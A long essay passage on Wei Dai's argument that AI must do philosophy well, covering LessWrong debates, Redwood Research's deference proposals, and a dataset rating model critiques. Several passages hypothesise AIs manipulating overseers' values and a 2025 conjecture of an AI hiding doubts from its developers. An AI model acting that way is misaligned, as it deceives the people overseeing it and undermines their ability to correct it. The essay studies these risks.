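4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure their "fair share" of the universe until they have solved the problems.

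Dai had described the first three approaches in 2013. Others suggested the last two, which made him slightly more optimistic. The fourth is the Long Reflection, which he thought he had picked up from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Dai expected it to take at least a hundred years, and thought that for planning purposes this was not very different from a million years.

In his post, Dai argues that human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating make it hard to complete any of the routes without something going wrong. He doesn't refute them one by one, but his other writing makes the main obstacle to each fairly clear. Routes 1 to 3 are difficult because, as he wrote in 2013, the philosophical problems are very old and nobody understands how philosophers solve them. Route 4 needs the whole world to cooperate for a very long time. Route 5 works only if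 enough users care about philosophy, everyone else's ignorance doesn't cause a disaster in the meantime, and AIs keep people's judgement sound for as long as the work takes. One reader also objected to Route 5 because people who are free to use their shares as they like might do things that horrify everyone else.

A commenter with a background in physics distrusted any argument that lists the only ways something could happen, since the writer may lack imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways he and others could think of, and that repeated failure to find an easy one was some evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that Soviet physicists had rejected a whole family of theories for years because of an inconsistency that seemed unavoidable. Physicists elsewhere found a way to calculate around it and produced the most precise theory in physics,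 although its mathematics is still inconsistent. AI alignment might likewise succeed without anyone settling the philosophy. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists knew their theory worked because experiments kept confirming it, and nobody has a comparable test for an answer in ethics.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether people need to solve philosophy to get a pretty good future or only to get the best possible one. Dai thought there was a significant chance that a pretty good future would be easy to get, but he didn't want to rely on it. William_S came to accept that more work on philosophy was worthwhile because so much value was at stake, but not that people were doomed to a bad future without it. That seems a reasonable reading of the argument, as long as one leaves aside what could happen to the people who are supposed to deliberate.

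### Who looks after the overseers?

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented with a draft of the opinion he planned to run alongside his summary of the post in his Alignment Newsletter. He called the problem real and neglected but said he was most optimistic that route 5 would "just work". In that scenario, researchers would solve alignment, and enough of the people overseeing AIs would care about the philosophical questions to answer them.

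Dai replied that overseers also need protection from AIs that change the overseers' values, deliberately or by accident. Shah thought deliberate manipulation was mostly a matter of incentives and policy. He thought overseers who cared about philosophy would know that values can drift by accident, and that a corrigible AI that knew about their concern would be careful.

Dai then asked who these overseers would be. Companies compete for customers, so they will probably build AIs that obey their users, including users who don't care about philosophy and take risks. If the AIs obey the companies instead, a few people will have enormous power, which may corrupt them too. Shah hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers and that governments would stop ordinary users from seriously harming others. He agreed that the overseers' power was a problem.

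Alex Zhu, who posts as zhukeepa, had made a broader argument the year before in *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment* (2018). He imagined a button that makes one named person vastly more powerful. An AI that faithfully serves someone's wishes is a little like this button. The person would have human values, but might settle on a terrible belief and, with no equals left, never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. They might also do something irreversible without understanding what they were doing.

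One difficulty with Zhu's case is that he used "metaphilosophical competence" to mean a mixture of rationality and philosophical ability, because he suspected that enough of either would bring the other. He admitted that this was not obvious, and if it is false, a very rational overseer could still make the mistakes that worried him. Shah raised a different objection when Dai mentioned a companion post of Zhu's. He asked why people don't already face similar dangers if an AI faces serious ones while it is still becoming good at philosophy. Part of the answer is that nobody today has the power to impose a mistaken philosophy on everyone permanently, as the button would allow.

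### Which arguments should the AI show?

Even a well-meaning overseer with an obedient AI can have problems. Suppose millions of software minds work for the public, and an overseer has to decide whether to give them moral status, which would stop people from deleting them or making them work without their consent. She asks her AI to help her think it through. The AI knows six good arguments, but she has time for only three. One of the six is that the minds report pain, and another is that they learned from human writing and would report pain whether or not they felt any.

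The AI can pick and order three of six arguments in 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways. It knows her well and predicts that she will say yes after 70 of these presentations and no after the other 50. Every presentation is truthful and carries out her request. The AI could choose among them in several ways.

| What the AI could do | Why this does not leave the question to her |
|---|---|
| Show the strongest arguments first | The AI has to judge which are strongest, and that is much of the philosophical question |
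| Balance the arguments for and against | Three arguments cannot balance, and with four the result would depend on what the AI counts as one argument |
| Choose at random | She has a 70/120, or 58 per cent, chance of saying yes, so luck decides |
| Ask her which arguments she wants | Her reply may depend on how the AI words the question |
| Tell her that her answer depends on the presentation | She now knows about the problem but still has to decide |

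Telling her is clearly the best start, and a defender of corrigibility would expect the AI to do it. She could then make time for all six arguments, hear them in several orders, and bring in other people who would react differently. This would probably be enough for many decisions. It works less well if the AI knows a million arguments instead of six, because the AI must then choose which ones people see.

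Carlsmith uses this kind of case to show why an AI can't always just ask. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, there may not be time, or the way the AI explains it may determine the reply. He thinks people don't understand well where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and that an advanced AI will constantly meet cases unlike anything in ordinary human life. Such an AI could predict and influence adults far more thoroughly than a parent can predict and influence a small child. It would need to understand well what manipulation is and be willing to extend that understanding to new cases in ways people would endorse.

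Shah had suggested an answer to part of this in 2019. If some questions might damage an overseer's judgement, the AI could hold them back until it had helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. But the AI would still have to choose what to show people while they worked on the theory, and they would need some way to recognise risky questions before it was ready.

### Can people undo philosophical mistakes?

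The overseer can correct some mistakes later. If she refuses the minds moral status and reverses that decision in ten years, she can free those that still exist but not bring back the ones people have deleted. If she grants it and they also gain the vote, they could outnumber human voters, and she may not be able to reverse the decision. Waiting could also do harm, since the minds may be suffering in the meantime.

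Carlsmith thinks philosophical mistakes threaten humanity's whole future only if they lead it permanently down the wrong path. His examples include manipulation, early decisions about colonising space or governing the world, and AIs that follow a bad decision theory in a conflict. He would postpone as many of these problems as possible. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for ordinary research, then get the AIs' help with problems that need more human-like judgement. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

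A commenter on Dai's 2019 post proposed a general rule of never acting irreversibly on a philosophical answer. People might lose an astronomical amount of value by holding back, but they would avoid astronomical harm from a wrong answer. Meanwhile, individuals and groups could try out different answers locally, as people do over a lifetime. The rule is sensible for actions like the commenter's example of filling the universe with one kind of blissful matter. It helps less when all the options have permanent effects, as they do for the overseer, or when rivals won't wait.

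Dai also thought routes 2 and 3 had an advantage over corrigibility, because an AI that understood philosophy, or consulted idealised humans, might recognise that its user's values had changed for the worse and reverse the change. Shah answered that an overseer and a corrigible AI could switch to one of those designs later if it looked best, and that a corrigible AI would make the switch easier. Dai replied that any corruption of the user's values before the switch would probably remain, so people should start on those designs early.

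Shah is right that obedience keeps options open, but this only helps if people want to use them. If an overseer has come to believe in a bad idea, her obedient AI will help her act on it. She could still correct the mistake, but she won't want to. Corrigibility protects people fairly well against an AI's errors about what they want, but much less well against their own errors.

More time alone doesn't solve this either. Dai wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a solution seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, an account of the right way to deliberate about values so convincing that everyone accepts it. That standard is probably too high, since people have improved laws and customs for centuries without agreeing on how to deliberate, although they could usually try again after a mistake.

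Some safety researchers now expect people to hand over much more than research tasks. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers a world in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood would still have humans decide questions of long-run value, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. The AIs would remain corrigible to some group of humans and hand power and resources back to them.

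This follows the spirit of Christiano's plan, but Redwood Research admits that the AIs would face questions of value. They might have to decide how persuasive they may be when they lobby a government, whether the answer changes if a hostile AI is lobbying too, and whether a crime is acceptable if it makes an AI takeover much less likely. A human could rule on a few such cases, but the AIs might work fifty times faster than people, in thousands of copies. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni proposed foundational topics for aligned AIs to study before they make irreversible decisions. He thought they would need clearer views on what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake. If so, they would have to do some philosophy before they could follow a rule against catastrophic mistakes.

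### Does philosophical ability come with general ability?

All this would matter less if advanced AIs were good at philosophy anyway. Shah told Dai that their disagreement depended on whether a corrigible AI could help people with hard philosophical problems. Dai thought that metaphilosophy is itself philosophical, so if people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI probably won't help much. Shah replied that this could mean either that the problem is too hard for AI to help or that AI can't help unless people have made a start. He said the first would be no reason to work on the problem now, and he saw no argument for the second, because people could just tell the AI that they cared about the problem.

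Dai then compared philosophy with technology. Engineers can use experiments to find out when a machine's ideas don't work, so they can push it hard without it going "off the rails". Philosophy has no equivalent test. Developers also have more reason to improve technical skill, because customers pay for it. He expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, and so to widen the gap between them.

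Shah expected developers to produce AIs in roughly the way evolution and upbringing produce people, so AIs would have a similar mix of abilities. He thought they would have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from, and that because humans are only just capable of philosophy, there might be more room for improvement there than in technology. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai conceded that AIs might become good at philosophy without special effort, but thought it risky to count on this. If they didn't, he argued, nobody would know what to do, or be able to tell whether an AI that seemed helpful was leading people astray. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument. He was still optimistic, but he removed the optimism from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

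Carlsmith separates an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. He broadly accepts the usual view that capability will arrive eventually, because an AI that is better than humans at everything will be better at their philosophy too. It would know how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case, but it might not be motivated to extend it the same way. He considers disposition the harder problem, especially if ethics has no objectively correct method. Two careful thinkers can start from the same moral practices and disagree about medical experiments on pigs because they extend their concepts differently. Teaching an AI to extend concepts as we do might then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

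He thinks developers can start now by training AIs on good examples of people reasoning through real dilemmas, improving how people judge arguments they could not have produced, and studying how AIs reason in unfamiliar situations. They can also use AIs to help with all of this.

In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai listed several difficulties he thought Carlsmith had underrated. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and philosophy has no final standard to base it on. Relying on human judges is unsafe when a superhuman AI is searching for whatever they will approve. Methods that use AI to help people supervise stronger AI have been unimpressive so far, and seem to face special difficulties in philosophy. An AI may also look philosophically competent without having learned everything important that human philosophers do.

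His last objection was that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. Developers would therefore have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce all the traditions with their errors, or find some compromise, and he thought none of these acceptable. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He regards "whose philosophy?" as the same kind of question as "aligned to whom?" and does not try to answer either. That is reasonable in an essay about technique, but it leaves out the questions that most people would want a say in.

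The danger Dai stressed most was timing. He thought that if AIs overtook people in most fields while their philosophy lagged or went wrong, it would be too late to stop. Carlsmith can say that the ability will catch up, though he acknowledges that how soon may matter. But it would come too late for any permanent decisions AIs had already made.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons:

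- Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AIs could do it quickly.
- Superintelligent AIs could devise clever ways to produce philosophically able AIs.
- Humans know some philosophical truths, so developers can presumably imitate whatever enables humans to know them.

The first reason is also a reason for doubt, because the experiments that slow scientists down also correct their mistakes. The third assumes that people can copy an ability they don't understand, which Dai had doubted. A reader told Forethought that good reasoning might not carry over from subjects where people can check the answers. Forethought had already acknowledged this possibility in the piece, but argued that its proposal gets people about as close to the right answers as they can get. That may be true, but people still wouldn't know whether they were close enough to make an irreversible decision.

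Redwood Research takes a middle position. It thinks AIs need wisdom, strategic judgement and philosophical ability before people can safely hand over all the work, and that companies may not prioritise these. It hopes for what it calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out good enough keep making their successors wiser and better aligned. These AIs would need only to match the best human experts. Its rough guess is that, given a good start, they would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rival projects. This estimate is less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies only if people have already done the difficult part, which is building AIs that start out good enough.

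Disagreement among experts worries Dai more than it worries Redwood Research. Redwood Research names four safety researchers who disagree a great deal, including Shah, and thinks AIs with judgement as good as any of theirs would probably do well enough, though perhaps several times more slowly than they could have done. Evidence can settle many of the researchers' disputes, and AIs could pursue several approaches in parallel. This is plausible for AI safety research, where experiments help, but less convincing for ethics. Redwood Research itself notes that people may be unable to reach a highly accurate answer in philosophy however hard they try, and that checking a project that would have taken people years could also take years.

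Philosophical ability could conflict with obedience. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) suggests that an AI trained to be certain it should serve human values may suppress any reasoning that raises doubts, which would distort its philosophy. Or it may follow the reasoning, conclude that its certainty is unjustified, and hide that conclusion from its developers. A similar conflict could affect corrigibility, because humans are not very good at philosophy or strategy. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, developers can't assume that an obedient AI will stay obedient when they make it better at philosophy.

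Dai later noticed that AIs that were bad at philosophy might realise this, understand what it implied, and help bring about a pause, which would be a narrow way out of the situation he feared most. He thought they would probably lack this insight by default, but that giving it to them might be somewhat easier than making them philosophically competent. Redwood Research would give its AIs a similar duty, to keep checking whether people should still defer to them and to bring humans back if not. It also warns that AIs may find it hard to judge how far they can be trusted.

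## Why did so few people work on the problem?

Shah and Carlsmith took Dai's problem seriously, and many people on LessWrong seem to have done the same, but hardly any of them went on to work on it.

### Readers were interested

Dai's 2010 post drew 266 comments, more than any other post in *Meta-Philosophy*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. The table gives the scores of his main posts on 17 February 2025, taken from that index, and on 24 August 2026, taken from the links below *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. A dash means there was no figure or Dai had not yet written the post.

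| Dai's post | Score, Feb 2025 | Score, Aug 2026 | Comments, Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First argument (July 2010) | 56 | – | 266 |
| Normativity (April 2013) | 29 | 29 | 56 |
| Three ways to build a philosophical AI (July 2013) | 37 | 37 | 86 |
| Philosophical method (February 2019) | 76 | 86 | 30 |
| Five routes to a good future (February 2019) | 59 | – | 31 |
| His lack of company (September 2023) | 155 | 174 | 78 |
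| Humanity's own flaws (July 2026) | – | 246 | – |

The scores are hard to compare across years. LessWrong's readership has changed since 2010, and the site now gives more weight to votes from established users, so a rise from 56 to 246 does not mean that four times as many people approved. The fall in comments may not mean much either, since readers in general may have argued less and voted more. A 2013 post by someone else about utility functions had 73 points and 118 comments, while a 2020 post on conceptual engineering had 139 points and 50 comments. Still, Dai's posts on philosophy always had readers, and the recent ones scored well.

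Much less research followed. In February 2025 the index listed 38 posts, nine of them by Dai. The others include some serious work, such as Zhu's two posts from 2018, Issa Rice's 2019 post on deliberation as a way to find out what people really want, and Abram Demski's 2020 posts on normativity. They also include "22 Axioms for All Existences", which readers voted down to −42. The only funding that appears in the index is the $25,000 in prizes for AI Impacts' 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. The announcement got 82 points, and the post naming the winners got 40 points and three comments.

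Technical safety research was also a small field, but not nearly as small. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts an estimate of 300 full-time researchers and argues that this was far too few.

### How Dai saw it

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why so few others were working on the problem. He had become interested in science at about ten, and by asking what lay behind each subject he had moved on to the philosophy of science at 15, probability at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he estimated that at each one, 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had come that far went no further.

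Dai's estimate would nearly explain why so few people worked on the problem. If between 1% and 10% of people take each of the four steps from science to metaphilosophy, then between one in 100 million (0.01⁴) and one in 10,000 (0.1⁴) complete all four. LessWrong had about 100,000 visitors a month in 2011. Even if all of them had started with Dai's interest in science, about ten would have reached metaphilosophy at the higher rate, and probably none at the lower.

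However, a commenter who had been a philosophy graduate student thought that a few hundred people a year reach the same questions. They go to graduate school, decide that they will never answer all the questions, and settle for good publications on some small part of the subject. He had noticed that the job market rewarded people for being dogmatic about their own theories. One of his professors had a cynical theory that you should never mention an interesting flaw in your own paper, because a reviewer who spots it will see a chance to write an easy reply and so recommend publication. If the commenter is right, quite a lot of people reach Dai's questions, but in universities, where few have any reason to think about AI.

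Dai had a better idea of what was happening within AI safety, mostly from private conversations. He described four people without naming them:

- Person A expects the first powerful AI to gain a big lead. If it is aligned, it can quickly produce software copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them.
- Person B has an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent and is fairly sure that it will work, but is too busy to write it up.
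- Person C keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things.
- Person D thinks the problem is important and too neglected, but is better suited to making AIs do what their users intend.

One commenter asked for Person B's idea, even as "a pile of crappy notes-to-self", but nobody in the thread produced it. None of the four had misunderstood Dai or thought the subject was nonsense, but each had a sensible reason to spend their time on something else. Dai had also listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody on them had mentioned the problem.

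### What the commenters answered

The longest answer came from a commenter, apparently Connor Leahy, who was building a company at the time. He called the concept of metaphilosophy hopelessly broad because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it, which he said usually means that a concept is confused. Dai had also written that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", but for him this made it strange that he was almost alone in working on it.

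The breadth Leahy objected to does not rule out progress, because mathematics is also very broad and people make progress in it by working on small parts. But Dai's readers had few small parts to start on. One researcher who thought his own work might count as metaphilosophy said he would rather begin with a set of interesting questions and look for a category later. Someone else agreed with Dai almost completely but still found it hard to see "a workable attack on the problem".

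Leahy also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing them against the world. Physicists build particle accelerators to get a little more evidence, and he thought philosophers should do something similar by founding institutions, developing technology and persuading people. He expected to learn more philosophy from running a company than from thinking hard in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clear up and who had ever done it successfully. Leahy answered that it had made him less confused about his values and about how to make decisions, but he did not name a philosophical problem anyone had solved this way.

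Another commenter's milder version of this view is easier to defend. People learn rules of thumb in situations where experience exposes their mistakes, and then try those rules on abstract questions. The commenter's example was the Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Gamblers had practical reasons to avoid such sets, and philosophers later used them to argue that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss. On this account, people whose reasoning goes far beyond tested experience will make larger and larger mistakes. Dai could not think of any such rule behind his own early ideas about probability and decisions.

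Leahy's most radical suggestion was that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences. Dai had considered this and wished more people would study it. Another commenter pointed out that this would make the work more urgent, because if several ways of doing philosophy are equally correct, a clever AI cannot discover the one people want, and people have to choose before they hand philosophy over to it. Leahy called this "not an unreasonable position" but thought slowing AI down had to come first.

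Others expected capable AIs to do the work. One asked why the worry was not just part of getting an AI to do what its user means. On this view, someone who asks an AI to do what is ethically best does not want its first bad guess, so a sensible AI would improve its philosophy before doing anything drastic. This is the hope behind corrigible AI, and Dai mostly repeated the replies he had given Shah. He added that even if a language model had learned to do good philosophy, its users might not know how to get the model to do it, because they often cannot recognise good philosophy.

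One commenter doubted there was much to explain, since most ideas from a single person with no institution behind them get little response, whether or not they are good.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

MIRI was the natural place to work on Dai's problem, but from 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research, including decision theory and logical uncertainty. These are also philosophical problems, and Dai cared about both, but researchers can hope to prove things about them. One reader of the 2023 post said this kind of research had made slow but visible progress and produced a steady stream of papers. Someone with Dai's interests could therefore find colleagues and publish results by working on these related problems instead.

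A theorist in the same thread thought that researchers should in any case develop a theory of agents first, and then use it to model an agent that reasons about philosophical questions. If the theorist was right, more people were working on Dai's problem than he counted, though indirectly. MIRI's choice probably deprived Dai of his most likely collaborators, but MIRI was small, and its choice does not explain what hundreds of people who joined the field later worked on.

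Most of those later arrivals worked on machine learning, where a researcher can try an idea on a real model and soon find out whether it works. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the control of superhuman systems "an ML problem, one we can do real science on". The chance to test ideas this way appeals to talented young engineers, and philosophy offers nothing like it. But few people were working on the problem with Dai even in 2010 and 2013, when hardly anyone on LessWrong was training large models. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, which came in 2018, let people like Person D say clearly why the problem was not theirs, but they had already been leaving it alone for years.

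The shortage of philosophers goes back further. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai recalled a philosopher who thought his questions important but saw "not much of an appetite among AI researchers for this kind of work". The philosopher had considered working on such questions himself but chose something else. He was also discouraged because Derek Parfit had tried very hard to convince other philosophers of his view of ethics and had persuaded very few.

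Throughout, Dai mostly commented on other people's posts and occasionally wrote down an idea of his own. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, he says that his best ideas came from mailing lists and forums, but that he is embarrassed when people ask what he does as an "independent researcher". This approach suits someone looking for problems, but it gives other people no project to join.

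One reader of the 2023 post argued at length that Dai had done too little to attract people to the problem. Yudkowsky had written hundreds of essays and some very popular fan fiction, and had helped to start organisations. MIRI had given theorists a set of problems, and the AI companies offered salaries and publications. Dai had done none of this. The reader thought Dai would have gathered at least a small following if he had published regular progress reports between the ages of 35 and 45. Others suggested regular retreats or a research group.

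Dai had considered promoting the problem by using his fame from cryptography or offering prizes with his own money. He held back partly out of inertia and partly because he feared attracting people who were not careful thinkers. He also thought that ideas should get attention on their merits, and that paying to promote them would send the wrong signal. His restraint was understandable, but it left the subject without an organisation, a budget or a list of starter problems.

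The comparison with Yudkowsky suggests that this mattered a lot. His ideas were at least as strange in 2000 as Dai's were in 2010, yet he ended up with an institute, a forum and eventually a field. His message was also easier to grasp, because anyone can see why it would be bad if a machine killed everyone. The lack of an institution and the lack of an obvious first step probably explain most of the neglect. Each made the other worse, since an institution might have found some first steps, and a promising one might have attracted an institution.

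### Problems that leaders cannot see

Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers working on alignment, but when Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do so, Dai felt bad about it and didn't know why. One morning in November 2025 he woke up with what seemed to be the reason, a theory that also partly explains why the problem was neglected and why that neglect is dangerous.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, until the problem appears to be solved. A problem can be illegible, and so not delay a release, because it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. He treats the distinction as sharp for simplicity, but says there are many degrees in between.

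Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. They can see one that needs six more years of research, but not another that needs ten.

| What safety researchers achieve | AI released in | Work still to do on the hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Save two years on the visible problem | Year 4 | 6 years |
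| Save two years on the hidden problem | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Make the leaders see the hidden problem | Year 10 | None |

Good research on the visible problem makes things worse here because it leads to an earlier release. Research on the hidden problem helps somewhat, though Dai doubts that a company would bother to implement a solution to a problem it didn't know it had. Making the hidden problem visible does the most good. He concludes that this is almost as good as solving it and deserves the highest priority. He also warns that work on a hidden problem can become harmful once leaders notice that problem, if other problems are still hidden. A research group should then move on, which few groups find easy.

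Dai thought he had not put this into words before and asked readers for earlier statements of it, but he had come very close in his 2023 exchange with Leahy. Leahy wanted to limit computing power to gain time. Dai observed that most such campaigns rested on the danger of AIs deceiving people and taking over, and asked what would happen if someone solved that problem quickly, or seemed to. The case for a pause would then collapse while the other problems remained unsolved. He called this "another way that working on alignment could be harmful".

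The theory also applies to Dai's own problem. If leaders cannot see a danger, researchers and funders probably cannot see it either, so nobody pays for work on it. A few days later, Dai posted *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of 25 entries from his own writing. They include open questions in decision theory and metaethics, faults in particular proposals (including his own updateless decision theory), the corrupting effects of power, and the need for philosophically competent AIs. The post had 151 points on LessWrong by August 2026. Dai thought some of the problems had become easier for others to see over the years, perhaps partly because of him, but that AI philosophical competence was still largely illegible "and hence neglected".

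This can't be the whole explanation, because Persons C and D and most of the people who commented in 2023 could see the problem and still did other things. It fits people with money and authority better, since they had probably never heard of metaphilosophy. Leahy described how metaphilosophy would sound to a politician worried about jobs or a young person who can't afford a home. Even on LessWrong, one of Dai's sympathisers disliked the word, because philosophers had been doing metaphilosophy for centuries without calling it that, and because people tend to avoid anyone who uses the term.

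Dai found his list discouraging because he could not see how all those problems would become clear to the right people. He hoped that future AI advisers might explain them, but such advisers would need to be good at philosophy. He thought it might do more good to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders who accepted this would not go ahead just because they knew of no problems. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai also wrote that solving the problems directly was probably not the best use of philosophers' time, and that they should instead explain them to AI researchers and decision-makers.

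### Objections to the theory

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for anything. One noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders do not wait, the conclusion reverses. Suppose the company in the example will release its AI in year 5 whatever happens. Saving two years on the visible problem lets researchers solve it a year before the release instead of a year after, without reducing the time left for the hidden problem. Dai replied that his argument still holds for whichever problems do delay a release. That is correct, but it narrows the argument, and researchers must guess which problems those are.

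Carlsmith's own case shows how hard the guess can be. A critic expected him to work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that a company would delay a model because this document was mediocre. If so, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with worse instructions. The critic also argued that safety research is most productive shortly before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the problems in experiments. By then the problems would also be easy to see, so Dai's rule would steer people away from them just as they became easier to solve.

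Dai anticipated that Christiano, who had defended his early work on training models with human ratings of their answers, might also reply that some hidden problems may be too hard to attack until people have learned from the visible ones. Dai answered that there may be other problems, even less visible, that would be safer and more valuable to work on. John Wentworth, whose mathematics Ruthenis used, agreed with Dai's conclusion but not with his reasoning. He distrusted any argument against doing good work because other people will respond badly to it. He objected to much research on visible problems because he thought it makes the hidden ones worse, and his main example was training on human ratings. Dai had raised a similar worry in 2023, that such training might replace a model's good philosophy with arguments that merely look good to users.

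Other readers thought the idea was sound but not new. One, commenting on the copy of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, pointed to a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagines a company close to building a transformative AI, with less careful rivals not far behind, and asks what technical research today would improve its plans. Answering that question already means looking for problems the company has not noticed. On this reading, Dai and the more practical researchers disagree about which problems leaders will notice without help. The practical researchers expect misbehaving AIs to make the dangers obvious in time. Dai does not expect philosophical problems to become obvious in a similar way, and he has a point, because a bad answer in ethics need not cause any visible failure.

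The most troubling objection is that people may overlook a problem because it isn't real. A sceptic worried that Dai's advice would move scarce talent from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples. Dai had deliberately given none, because he thought most readers would dismiss or fail to understand any real but illegible problem he named. He is probably right, but people would also dismiss an imaginary problem, so their reaction isn't evidence of whether a problem is real. Critics can examine the specific problems in his list of 25, so the list answers the objection better than the theory does.

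A critic who replied to Dai on LessWrong agreed that some work on metaphilosophy was worth doing, but wanted its scope to be much narrower. He thought Dai's problems were so general that solving them was either impossible or required a superintelligence, and he feared that people would use the lack of a solution to justify policies with serious downsides, such as a pause in AI development. He would settle for securing perhaps 80 or 90 per cent of the future's value through a mixture of philosophy and politics, including bargains between groups with different moral views.

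This would at least give newcomers somewhere to start. Another participant replied that narrowing the subject too early would bring back the assumptions the subject was supposed to test, since people may be badly wrong about how to judge their present plans. He did not want most researchers to change direction, but he asked whether even one full-time person on metaphilosophy was too many for a field that should be hedging its bets.

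## How well do current AI systems do philosophy, and could anyone tell?

Dai's fears about timing depend on a prediction that AI will improve faster at mathematics, programming and science than at philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), he compared future AI philosophers to the image generators of the time, which could produce impressive landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers.

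### Why philosophy might lag

Image generators struggled with hands because hands take many poses and few training pictures show them in detail. Philosophy has a similar problem, since good examples are scarce and much of the text people call philosophy doesn't help. But hands are easier in some ways. Anyone can spot a bad one, people understand how hands work, and developers can photograph more examples. Dai thought philosophy had none of these advantages, so it could stay hard for much longer.

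Image generators got much better at drawing hands, as Dai noted in a later comment, but the leading models still could not count fingers. Given a picture with eight fingers, three answered ten and a fourth twelve.

One commenter suggested that AI image generators draw landscapes just as badly as hands, but people notice mistakes in hands more easily. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint landscapes that well would not get the number of fingers wrong, so AI's abilities were still uneven compared with a person's. The commenter's point is more worrying for philosophy, where readers may overlook bad arguments as easily as they overlook mistakes in landscapes.

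Another commenter argued that philosophy poses no special problem, because AIs could learn it from the existing literature and from human ratings. If they were still bad at it, people would notice and not put them in charge, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. And if people couldn't tell good philosophy from bad, they would have the same trouble with economic policy, so researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding good answers instead of answers that look good. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He was more worried that people would use new technology to make their current values permanent, or that AIs would manipulate them with bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

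On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai extended the prediction to long-term strategy. He argued that AI training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and that philosophy and strategy have neither. Forethought interviewed him in June 2026 on topics including whether such a lag is inevitable.

A test of philosophy alone can show whether models are improving in the subject at all, and whether the training that helps them in mathematics also helps them here. It cannot show whether the prediction is right, because the prediction is about a gap between fields.

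### Rating arguments

The most direct test is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, which measures whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. Several earlier datasets used factual questions, such as what a theory recommends, or recorded which theory a model agreed with. One of these was a 2024 dataset about problems like Newcomb's, which Oesterheld also worked on.

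This doesn't require knowing the right answer. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much total well-being as possible, is correct. But they can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is relevant.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique on its clarity, its correctness, the importance of the point it attacks and how successfully it attacks that point. They then gave it an overall score between 0 and 1. Emery Cooper rated almost all of the critiques, and five other people rated some.

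In one example, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports Dahlia's moral belief, and anyone can do that without sharing it. The three people who rated this critique gave it 0.05 or less. They gave at least 0.95 to a critique of the second premise, that anyone who calls all of Dahlia's beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it insightful.

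Cooper and colleagues scored models by comparing their rankings of each position's critiques with Emery Cooper's. The penalty for putting a pair of critiques in the wrong order is the difference between her two ratings, and a model's error on a position is the total penalty divided by the number of pairs. Suppose she rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the first two. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, by 0.4, so its error is 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13. The table gives some average errors over 255 positions.

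| Model | Year of version | Ranking error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 2025 | 0.083 |
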